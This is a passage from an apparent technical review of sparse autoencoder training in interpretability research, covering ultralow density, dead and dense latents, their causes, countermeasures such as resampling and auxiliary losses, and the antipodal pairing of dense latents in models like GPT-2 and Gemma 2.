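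Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster appears to be an artefact of training the autoencoder rather than a real property of the language model. Nanda was less sure, because an artefact of one training run shouldn't reappear with a different seed.

The two views are compatible if we separate the direction from the latents that point along it. Both of Nanda's autoencoders were trained on the same model's activations with the same objective. If that objective drives useless latents towards the quietest direction, the same direction should appear in both runs. It is then a real property of how the activations are distributed, but the model needn't use it to represent anything, and the thousands of latents along it don't represent thousands of features.

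As the *SynthSAEBench* experiments showed, training can produce very rare latents even when there are no equally rare features to learn. There is also evidence that the distribution of activations affects how many latents die. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same autoencoder design with the same settings left over 80% of latents dead in early layers of the protein model ESM3 and under 20% in later ones. If ultralow density latents are dying ones, their number could also vary a great deal between layers.

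The evidence suggests that the ultralow density cluster is an artefact whose form depends on the model, but it doesn't entirely rule out that the rare latents do something useful together, as the commenter also allowed. Removing them made Nanda's autoencoder about one percentage point worse, which is a very small drop given that they made up 60% of the dictionary.

### The single peak in TopK autoencoders

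Gao and colleagues saw only one peak. If the slow-dying hypothesis is right, two differences in their training could explain this. First, their autoencoders have no L1 penalty to push useless latents towards never activating. Second, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ has a 37% chance of counting as dead at any given time, and their additional loss term updates it when it does. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters more.

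In their sample of 15 million tokens, sampling error would also have broken up a peak as far left as the one in A/16, making it hard to recognise, but a cluster like Nanda's, with densities around $10^{-4.5}$, would have been easy to see.

### Matching latents between dictionaries

Shortly before Bricken and colleagues published their histograms, Robert Huben had found two peaks in a different statistic. In *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (2023), Huben took each latent's vector $d_i$ from one dictionary and looked for the most similar vector $d'_j$ in a larger one:

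$$\mathrm{MCS}_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}.$$

Huben compared six dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, trained on a layer of 128 neurons in a very small language model. The maximum cosine similarity (MCS) values between the dictionary of 1,024 latents and the one of 8,192 formed one peak near 1 and another near 0.3.

The lower peak is roughly what unrelated vectors would produce. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The largest of 8,192 such values is typically a little under four standard deviations, or about 0.33. Huben checked this with random dictionaries, and their distribution of values below 0.5 was nearly identical to that of the trained ones. Latents that had no match in one larger dictionary usually had none in another either, so the failure to match wasn't specific to a single comparison.

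The share of latents with a close match fell steeply as dictionary size increased, from more than 90% in the dictionary of 256 latents to less than 25% in the dictionary of 4,096. The number of matching latents still rose, from about 250 to at most about 1,000, but the number without a match rose much faster. Huben suggested that the unmatched latents could be dead, fitting noise, or meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary, and had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

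In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents, so a low share at 4,096 isn't a general rule. But these dictionaries were trained on text embeddings with 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions, so they had at most 1.3 latents per dimension, compared with 32 in Huben's dictionary of the same size. Huben's dictionary of 256 latents, with two per dimension, is the closer comparison.

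In an aside, Bricken and colleagues say they suspect that the density peaks partly explain Huben's result. They don't report testing whether their own ultralow latents lack matches, and Huben's analysis didn't include densities. The two studies also used different language models. Testing the link would require measuring density and best match for the same latents. Nanda's results make the link plausible, since decoder vectors that point in many unrelated directions should match another dictionary no better than random vectors do.

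Later studies of random seeds provide part of that test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, frequent latents with a clear meaning tend to reappear when the seed changes, while rare ones vary substantially. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seed, and again found two peaks of similarity. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, 42% had a close counterpart in a second run. The most frequent latents recurred in all eight other runs, and the rarest in none. But between these extremes, many latents without a counterpart fired more often than those with one, and some of them were easy to interpret. Low density can therefore explain at most part of the failure to match.

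Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that almost never reappeared had an average density of 0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. These averages differ by a factor of about 2.4, while the two main peaks of A/16 differ by a factor of 100. Some unstable latents may still have ultralow density, but the averages are not evidence that the unstable latents as a whole form an ultralow density cluster.

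Like Nanda's latents, the unstable latents have something in common that is more reproducible than the individual latents. Their decoder vectors lie mostly in a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the stable ones occupy, and roughly the same region appears in every run. Nanda's encoder vectors shared a single direction, but this region is much broader, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each training run divides the region among its latents differently.

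## Dead latents and why their share grows with dictionary size

Unlike ultralow density latents, which fire occasionally, dead latents never fire during the window that a study checks. They waste part of the dictionary, and in very wide dictionaries they can outnumber the live latents.

### Why a silent latent stays silent

Training changes a latent's weights only through tokens on which the latent fires. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one token, $e_i$ and $d_i$ the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, and $z_i$ its activation. The gradients of the squared error are

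$$\frac{\partial \|r\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial \|r\|^2}{\partial e_i} = -2\,(r\cdot d_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]\,(x-b_{\text{pre}}).$$

When $z_i = 0$, the gradients for the latent's encoder weights, decoder weights and bias are all zero. An L1 penalty doesn't help, because it also affects only latents that fire, and it lowers their activations.

A latent that fires on no token therefore keeps its current weights, and it can start firing only if something else in the autoencoder changes. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* distinguishes two cases. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent may have a positive input but never rank among the $k$ largest. Such a latent starts firing if the activations of the live latents shrink enough. A latent whose input is negative on every token usually starts firing only if the shared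 offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ changes.

Some latents are dead from the first training step because of their random initial weights. Others die later, when a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty pushes their pre-activations below zero on all tokens.

### Fewer firings per latent

Widening a dictionary at a fixed $k$ makes each latent fire less often on average, so it gets less training. Gao and colleagues use batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments, so with $k = 32$ all the latents together fire about 4.2 million times per batch. The last column assumes independent firings.

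| Latents | Average firings per latent per batch | Chance that an average latent misses the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 128 | practically 0 |
| 524,288 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2.1 million | 2 | 14% |
| 16.8 million | 0.25 | 78% |

In the largest dictionary, a latent with the average firing rate gets no gradient from most batches. A typical latent fires even less often, because a few frequent latents produce most of the firings. With the bell-shaped distribution assumed earlier ($s = 0.7$), a latent at the peak would fire about once in 15 batches.

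Longer training makes up for only part of this. The tokens needed for convergence grow only as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small, so the firings per latent over a whole run fall as about $n^{-0.4}$. Going from 32,768 to 16.8 million latents makes the dictionary 512 times larger but the number of tokens only 42 times larger, so the average latent fires a twelfth as many times during training. For GPT-4, where the exponent is about 0.65, it fires a ninth as many times. When Templeton and colleagues looked for the lowest loss at each computing budget, they similarly found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with the budget than the best number of training steps.

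Part of the increase in the share of dead latents may come from measurement. Over a window of 10 million tokens, an average latent in the dictionary of 16.8 million fires only 19 times. Under the same bell-shaped distribution, about 13% of that dictionary's latents would never fire in the window by chance, even if all of them were alive, compared with practically none in the dictionary of 32,768.

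### Dead shares in large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known figures for the share of dead latents, using three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries trained with the same L1 coefficient. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire over 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
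| 33.6 million | about 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 29 million more latents than the middle one but only about 9 million more live ones. Some 22 million of its latents were dead even though it lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that Claude could list, so a shortage of features to represent is unlikely to be the reason. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training might reduce the share of latents that are dead.

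Some of the 22 million latents may have been extremely rare rather than dead, since most latents with a density of $10^{-8}$ would not fire in a window of 10 million tokens.

In a test on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents were dead when they trained without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. The figures come from different language models, so comparing them doesn't give the exact effect of the countermeasures, but the second shows that most latents in a very wide dictionary can stay alive.

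The share of dead latents can also grow when the data stay the same. In *ELROND*, the study of image generators discussed earlier, the unused share rose from 27% with 2,048 latents to 86% with 65,536. If $k$ is 32 throughout, each latent fires an average of 781 times per pass over the 50,000 inputs in the smaller dictionary and 24 times in the larger one. Gradients for one concept may also contain fewer distinct features than general text.

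### Countermeasures

Resampling gives dead latents new weights. Bricken and colleagues did this at four points during training:

1. They listed the latents that had been silent over the preceding window.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on a large sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, they drew one of these inputs at random, with a probability proportional to its squared loss.
4. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the direction of that input, made the encoder vector fairly short, and set the bias to zero.

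A resampled latent fires on inputs like one that the dictionary had reconstructed badly. Each round of resampling moves silent latents out of the spike at the far left of the histogram and to the right, though some may die again. A histogram made shortly after a round can therefore show fewer dead latents than one made later. The histogram also depends on which latents are reset, since Nanda's density cut-off reset latents that fired rarely as well as dead ones.

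Ghost gradients, which Gao and colleagues credit to Jermyn and Templeton, give dead latents a gradient without reinitializing their weights. The method computes a second reconstruction from the dead latents alone and trains it to match the error of the main reconstruction. For this step it replaces the ReLU with an exponential function, which is positive even for negative inputs, so every dead latent receives some gradient. As a result, latents leave the spike gradually.

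The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues is similar but selects latents. On each token, it takes the dead latents with the largest inputs, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the main error $e = x - \hat{x}$. The full loss is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the reconstruction from the selected latents and $\alpha$ is typically $1/32$. This adds about 10% to the computing cost. It also reaches a large number of latents. With 90% of 2 million latents dead, 512 auxiliary activations per token come to about 36 per dead latent per batch, if they are spread evenly. As soon as a latent fires in the main reconstruction, it no longer counts as dead and leaves the auxiliary loss. Gao and colleagues report that this eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training. Besides shrinking the spike, it trims the left tail of the histogram by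 discouraging densities far below $10^{-7}$.

Their other main countermeasure is to initialize each encoder vector parallel to its corresponding decoder vector, so that the encoder matrix starts as the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to scale. The two matrices can diverge during training.

A simplified case with a single latent shows why this helps. Suppose the decoder vector $d$ has length one, there are no biases, and the encoder vector equals $d$. The latent's activation is $d\cdot x$ when this is positive, and its reconstruction leaves an error of

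$$\|x-(d\cdot x)\,d\|^2 = \|x\|^2-(d\cdot x)^2.$$

With transpose initialisation, every firing reduces the error from the start. If the encoder vector is unrelated to $d$, each firing adds a vector of length $z$ in an arbitrary direction, which raises the error by $z^2$ on average. The latent then reduces the error fastest by firing less, and it can end up dead. Transpose initialisation therefore keeps many latents out of the spike.

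According to Gao and colleagues, most of the reduction in dead latents comes from combining this initialisation with the auxiliary loss. With either technique or both, the number of dead latents rises early in training and then generally falls.

### One recipe, two very different results

Methods for reducing dead latents can work on one model and fail on another. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* used the same autoencoder, settings and auxiliary loss on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3.

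The difference lies in the activations. In AlphaFold3, a few entries of the activation vector have large values that barely change between inputs. If $\mu$ is the mean activation vector, a latent with encoder vector $w$ receives the input

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 in its pre-activation and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires. Nearly half of randomly initialised latents can be dead in this way before training begins.

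The study measures the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the size of the mean relative to the variation between inputs. It derives the share of latents whose input is negative on all of $N$ inputs as

$$P = \Phi(-C/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. GPT-2 has a $\gamma$ below 1, for which the formula predicts practically no such latents. For AlphaFold3, with a $\gamma$ of about 15, it predicts 39%.

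In a TopK autoencoder, a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest on at least one input. The predicted dead share then becomes

$$P \approx \Phi\big(t_k - C/\gamma\big), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n).$$

Since $t_k$ rises with $n$, this formula implies that wider dictionaries start with a larger share of dead latents. The table applies the formula to an invented case with $\gamma = 5$ and $k = 32$.

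| Latents | Predicted dead at the start | Predicted live |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 90.4% | about 200 |
| 8,192 | 96.5% | about 290 |
| 32,768 | 98.8% | about 410 |
| 131,072 | 99.6% | about 550 |

A dictionary 64 times as large starts with fewer than three times as many live latents. The formula assumes Gaussian signals and predicts the ranking of dead shares better than their exact values. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead share was 0.89 for TopK.

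Training revives many of these latents, but at very different speeds. In experiments on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that had only failed to rank revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of live latents shrank. Those with negative inputs took far longer because they depended on $b_{\text{pre}}$ learning the mean, and after 2 million steps it had moved only about 90% of the way there. When $b_{\text{pre}}$ was frozen, these latents never revived.

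The auxiliary loss can't reach this second group either, since it applies a ReLU before using the dead latents. It does prevent some new deaths. When the activations of live latents shrink, some of their inputs fall below zero, and the auxiliary gradient helps keep the latents from getting stuck there.

The remedy is to start $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the centre of the activations. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without this step, about 25% with the auxiliary loss alone, and almost none with centring. Centring wasn't enough for Evo1, a DNA model in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those directions could enter the top $k$, and about 58% were still dead after training. Rescaling all directions to equal variance prevented these deaths.

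A mean offset is unlikely to explain the 90% share of dead latents that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2 small, because GPT-2's $\gamma$ is low and their recipe already initializes $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the centre of the activations.

### Overlapping directions

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) propose a different cause of dead latents, a problem they call feature starvation. They attribute it to overlapping dictionary directions. For a fixed dictionary, each input has a best sparse set of activations under the L1 penalty. If two decoder vectors are nearly parallel, a tiny change in the input can switch the best choice from one to the other. An encoder that computes each activation from one dot product can't reproduce these jumps. Latents left out of the best set can end up with negative pre-activations, and then they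 get no gradient.

The instability grows with $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the active decoder vectors. For two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$, this eigenvalue is $1-|c|$. At a similarity of 0.99, $1/\lambda_{\min}$ is 100, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors. A larger dictionary should increase the instability, because more directions have to fit into the same number of dimensions.

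Chaudhry and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. When the true directions were strongly correlated, a TopK autoencoder with $k = 16$ left 97.7% of its latents dead, far more than when they were independent. Their own design, which combines an adaptive L1 penalty with a penalty on squared activations, left 40.9% dead. They then trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B:

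| L0, approximate | TopK dead | Their design dead | TopK variance explained | Their design variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58.0% | 40.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 46.9% |

None of these autoencoders used resampling or an auxiliary loss, so the TopK figures don't represent usual practice. For the same language model and dictionary size, He et al. aimed for only about 10% of latents to be silent over a much shorter window.

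It is also unclear which part of the new design keeps latents alive. Its formula gives less active latents an L1 penalty up to 1,000 times higher than more active ones, which should kill rare latents. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge this danger and delay the adaptive weights until training is under way. Yet they explain their results on Pythia-70M by saying that the weights penalise highly active latents more, the opposite of what the formula does. On that model, their design had fewer dead latents than TopK at an L0 of 32 (1.3% against 13.9%) but more at an L0 of 16 (6.6% against 2.3%).

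They suspect that some latents remain inactive because a short training run may contain too few examples of very specialised features. Changing the autoencoder's geometry would not fix this shortage of examples.

### Dead and duplicated latents by width

A latent can also be wasted because it points in nearly the same direction as another. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) counted both dead and duplicated latents. They treated a latent as dead if its density was below $10^{-6}$, and as duplicated if it belonged to a group of live latents with very similar decoder vectors. They averaged the duplication results over several similarity cut-offs. The table gives their results for GPT-2 small at an L0 of about 32, averaged over three seeds. MP-SAE selects latents one at a time, each according to what the previous ones left unexplained.

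| Latents | ReLU dead | ReLU duplicated | TopK dead | TopK duplicated | MP-SAE dead | MP-SAE duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 6 | 161 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 517 |
| 6,144 | 845 | 357 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 1,292 |
| 12,288 | 7,243 | 366 | 0 | 205 | 0 | 3,033 |

The share of dead latents in the ReLU autoencoder rose from 0.2% to 14% and then to 59% as the dictionary grew. In the last step, the dictionary doubled but the number of live latents fell slightly, from about 5,300 to 5,000. Raising L0 to about 130 reduced the dead latents in the widest dictionary to 119. This fits the explanation that latents die when firings are scarce, although a higher L0 also requires a weaker L1 penalty. The TopK autoencoder had no dead latents at any width. It used the auxiliary loss and has no L1 penalty, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

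The number of dead latents also depends on the model the autoencoder is trained on. With 12,288 latents and a similar L0, the ReLU design had 7,243 dead latents on GPT-2 small, 709 on Pythia-160M and none on the image model CLIP, although all three models have activation vectors of 768 entries. TopK with the auxiliary loss had no dead latents on these three models but an average of 1,300 on another image model, DINOv2, where the number varied widely between seeds.

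The causes therefore lie partly in the data and partly in the training:

| Cause | Source | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean much larger than the variation | Data | Centring the activations |
| Variance concentrated in a few directions | Data | Rescaling directions to equal variance |
| Strongly correlated feature directions | Data | Penalising squared activations, perhaps |
| Too few examples of rare features | Data | More text |
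| Unrelated encoder and decoder vectors at the start | Training | Transpose initialisation |
| High learning rate or strong sparsity penalty | Training | Lowering them |
| Few firings per latent in a wide dictionary | Training | Auxiliary loss, resampling, longer training |

Dictionary size appears directly only in the last row, but it can also worsen the problems in other rows. For example, the TopK formula depends on both $\gamma$, a property of the data, and the ratio $k/n$.

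### A fully used dictionary can still be a poor one

Gao and colleagues found that dead latents make reconstruction substantially worse and waste computing power. On ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary of 8,192 latents captured 73.

But an autoencoder can have few dead latents without having learned anything. Centred autoencoders for ESM3 had almost none at initialisation, when every direction was still random. Other measures have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

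Choi and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 12,288 known directions and found that the dictionary with more dead latents recovered those directions better. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder ended with no dead or duplicated latents, but its decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 to the true directions they were matched with, compared with roughly 0.14 for random vectors. When the frequencies followed a steep power law, 1,723 latents were dead, but the average similarity rose to 0.36.

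A dictionary with no dead latents can also waste capacity on duplicates. In the widest MP-SAE dictionary for GPT-2 small, a quarter of the latents were duplicated. In the Llama experiments of Chaudhry and colleagues, the design with fewer dead latents had worse reconstruction, explaining much less of the variance.

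## Dense latents

Dense latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, which puts them at the opposite end of the histogram from dead latents. There are few of them, but they fire so often that they can produce a sizeable share of all firings. Researchers disagree about whether they are faults of the autoencoder or reflect something that the language model represents on a large share of tokens.

### How many there are

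Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted dense latents in dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, using 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. In every dictionary, fewer than 0.06% of the latents were dense, or at most 78. If 78 latents had an average density of 20%, they would account for about 16 of the latents active on each token, out of an average total (L0) that was below 100 in all these dictionaries.

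The number of dense latents depends on the training method. In the comparison, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more of them than Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and which train with an L1 penalty. The exception was the sparsest dictionaries, where the share of dense latents was close to zero. JumpReLU autoencoders had about as many dense latents as TopK ones, or fewer.

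With a cut-off of 1% instead of 10%, Gated autoencoders have about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more when L0 is relatively high. They seem to have many frequent latents, but fewer extremely frequent ones than JumpReLU autoencoders.

The cause is probably the training loss. A Gated autoencoder whose two computations share weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder, but the JumpReLU loss penalises the number of active latents (L0) instead of their summed activations (L1). If a latent's activation is typically ten times as large as the others', each firing adds ten times as much to an L1 penalty, but only as much as any other latent's firing to an L0 penalty. An L0 penalty therefore discourages frequent, strong firing less than an L1 penalty does. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the JumpReLU researchers guessed, without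 having checked, that switching to an L1 penalty would get rid of the dense latents but worsen reconstruction.

### When most firings come from dense latents

Dense latents can also account for most of a dictionary's activations. An autoencoder that may use $k$ latents per token can learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and use them on every token, much as principal component analysis does. This works poorly when $k$ is small, but with $k = 512$ and activation vectors of 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small, it leaves out only the 256 directions with the least variance.

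To look for solutions with many dense latents, Gao and colleagues measured the average density of the densest latents in each dictionary. They took as many latents as the activation vector has entries, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. If those latents produced all the firings, their average density would be 4% at $k = 32$ and 67% at $k = 512$. These solutions began to appear around $k = 256$ and were clear at $k = 512$.

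In the same range, the relationship between $k$ and reconstruction error also departs from its earlier trend, and at $k = 512$ adding latents to the dictionary hardly reduces the error. Removing a single latent begins to affect more than a few of the language model's predictions. Gao and colleagues also had the informal impression that the latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

Some dense latents are unavoidable in the smallest dictionaries. With 2,048 latents, the mean density is already above the 10% cut-off at $k = 256$. With 131,072 latents and $k = 512$, the mean is only 0.4%, so training could in principle have spread the firings over many rare latents.

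### The same few latents in GPT-2 small

At ordinary values of $k$, dense latents are few enough to examine by hand. Gao and colleagues looked at the densest ones in autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that differed in dictionary size and other training choices. The same ones kept turning up:

| Approximate density | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| 40% | Later positions in the context, more strongly the later they are |
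| 35% | Earlier positions, more strongly the earlier they are, but not the first |
| 30% | The first position |
| 20% | Repetitive text, such as series of dates, chapter numbers or chess moves |

The two position latents would probably fire even more often if TopK didn't cut off their weaker activations. They look like two halves of one variable, with one latent for each end of the context.

The first-position latent's activation on the first token is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8, and it is much lower everywhere else. These autoencoders used contexts of 64 tokens, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of the data, and a latent with a density of 30% has about 19 of every 20 firings on other tokens. Those weak firings had no recognisable pattern, and Gao and colleagues suspected they came from interference with the first-position direction. The repetition latent's strongest activations also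 make sense, but most of a random sample of its activations don't.

The ten densest latents often included pairs whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The first-position latent and the repetition latent always seemed to have such an opposite, and the less dense member of each pair always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs are a failure of optimisation, in which the less dense latent cancels out spurious activations of the denser one.

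### Retraining without the dense directions

If dense latents are failures of optimisation, their number should depend on the training and not much on the data. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using TopK autoencoders for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer:

1. They trained an autoencoder and found the subspace that its dense latents span.
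2. They set the part of every activation vector that lies in this subspace to zero. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, $x$ becomes $x - Px$.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on the altered activations.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equally large set of latents that were not dense, and trained a third autoencoder.

With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control autoencoder learned far more. Dense latents evidently depend on particular directions in the activations, because otherwise the first autoencoder would have learned new ones.

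Dense latents mostly come in opposite pairs, so 100 of them span only about 50 dimensions, while 100 other latents can span up to 100. The control is therefore stricter in that it probably removed more dimensions and still left the dense latents intact. But it is weaker in that the dense directions probably carry much more of the variance. The experiment can't distinguish between directions that the language model uses for something and directions in which its activations merely vary a lot.

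Training longer doesn't remove dense latents either. Their number stabilized within about 100,000 training steps. By contrast, more of Bricken and colleagues' ultralow density latents died as training went on.

A 2025 workshop paper with a similar title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that autoencoders with different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. This would make sense if several dense variables are active on most tokens, because any set of directions that spans the subspace would then reconstruct it about equally well, and sparsity would do little to favor one set over another. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the language model's dense features without lining up with them. The variation between seeds seems to conflict with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most frequent latents in their dictionaries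 recurred in every other run. Different autoencoders or different criteria for a match could explain the discrepancy.

### Antipodal pairs

The opposite latents that Gao and colleagues noticed are typical of dense latents in general. To measure how closely a latent $i$ comes to having an exact opposite, Sun and colleagues define an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

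where $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder vectors. If another latent's encoder and decoder vectors have cosine similarities of −0.95 and −0.97 with those of latent $i$, the score is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, since the product of two positive numbers is positive too, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Scores close to 1 occurred only where both similarities were close to −1.

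The score rises strongly with density. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9, which requires both similarities to be below −0.9. Random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so this can't be chance. The pattern also appeared in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B with a JumpReLU autoencoder and in GPT-2 small with a TopK autoencoder.

An autoencoder needs two latents to cover both directions along a line from the shared offset, because activations can't be negative. A latent can add its decoder vector to the reconstruction but can't subtract it.

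### Why two latents, and why at most half the tokens

Dorrell worked out when an autoencoder with an L1 penalty should use one latent for a line and when it should use two. Suppose the activations vary only along a single line, and let $x$ be the position on it. The offset sits at some point $b$. One latent covers positions above $b$, the other covers positions below it, and each activation is the distance from $b$. If the L1 penalty is weak enough for reconstruction to be nearly perfect, the best offset is the one that minimises the average activation,

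$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |x_t - b|.$$

The value of $b$ that minimises this sum is the median of the positions.

Here are two invented examples with ten tokens each:

| Positions on the line | Offset | Latent above fires on | Latent below fires on | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 (a median) | 5 | 4 | 22 |
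| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 (the median) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

In the example with three zeros, the variable is on for most tokens. Its median lies in the middle of the data, so the optimal solution has a latent on each side. In the example with seven zeros, the variable is off more than half the time, so its median is zero. No values lie below zero, so one latent is enough. The optimal solution changes from two latents to one when the variable is active on exactly half of the tokens, which Dorrell confirmed in simulations.

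At most half the tokens can lie strictly above a median and at most half strictly below it, so neither latent can fire on more than 50% of tokens.

Dorrell also considered the case where a small group of tokens lies far out on the line. A third latent for that group doesn't help, because it would have to point in the same direction as an existing latent and would need the same activation.

According to Dorrell, this explains why dense latents in language models fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. But most of these latents come from TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. If the number of firings matters instead, an offset of 0 is better for the variable with three zeros because it needs seven firings instead of nine, and the single latent then has a density of 70%. The two kinds of penalty lead to similar results when positions follow a bell curve, because the most common value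 is then also the median, and an offset there lets the autoencoder ignore the largest number of small deviations. For lopsided distributions, an L0 penalty could produce latents with densities above 50%. The radiology study mentioned earlier reports a few such latents, which fire on almost all samples.

Dorrell also cites the finding that the pairs disappear in autoencoders that allow negative activations and keep the $k$ largest by absolute value. The theory predicts this, because one signed latent can cover a whole line. Dorrell credits the result to Sun and colleagues, but it isn't in the second version of their paper.

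### Cancelling errors or dividing a line

Gao and colleagues conjecture that one latent in a pair cancels spurious activations of the other, which would require both to fire on the same tokens. In Dorrell's theory, the two latents cover opposite sides of an offset, so they should never fire together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that paired latents never do. Cancellation would also be inefficient in a TopK autoencoder, because it would use two of the $k$ active latents to produce a combined output of roughly zero.

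This is good evidence against the conjecture as a general account, but Gao and colleagues made it about their own GPT-2 autoencoders, and nobody seems to have reported how often the pairs there fire together. Their first-position latent looks like a counterexample to Dorrell's theory. Only 1.6% of tokens come first in the context, so this variable should need only one latent. But the number of latents needed depends on how activations vary along the line, and activations on the other 98.4% of tokens presumably aren't all at the same point. If they scatter around a typical value enough to matter for reconstruction, the variable is dense after all, with small deviations on both sides and one very large value for first tokens. This would explain the weak firings without a pattern and the uninterpretable partner. The pair would then be a correct solution to the training problem, even though only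 one of its latents is interpretable.

### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They describe six classes and an automatic test for each:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size |
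| Context-binding | Whichever main idea is active in the current text | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the encoder vector lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
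| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Word type predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

**Position.** For these latents, Sun and colleagues correlated the projection of the activations onto the decoder vector with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the beginning of the text. Sentence and paragraph trackers were hard to tell apart because line breaks usually follow full stops. One paragraph tracker did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted only for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraphs. Such a variable would plausibly be dense because every token has a position and the model needs it to predict, for example, when a sentence will end.

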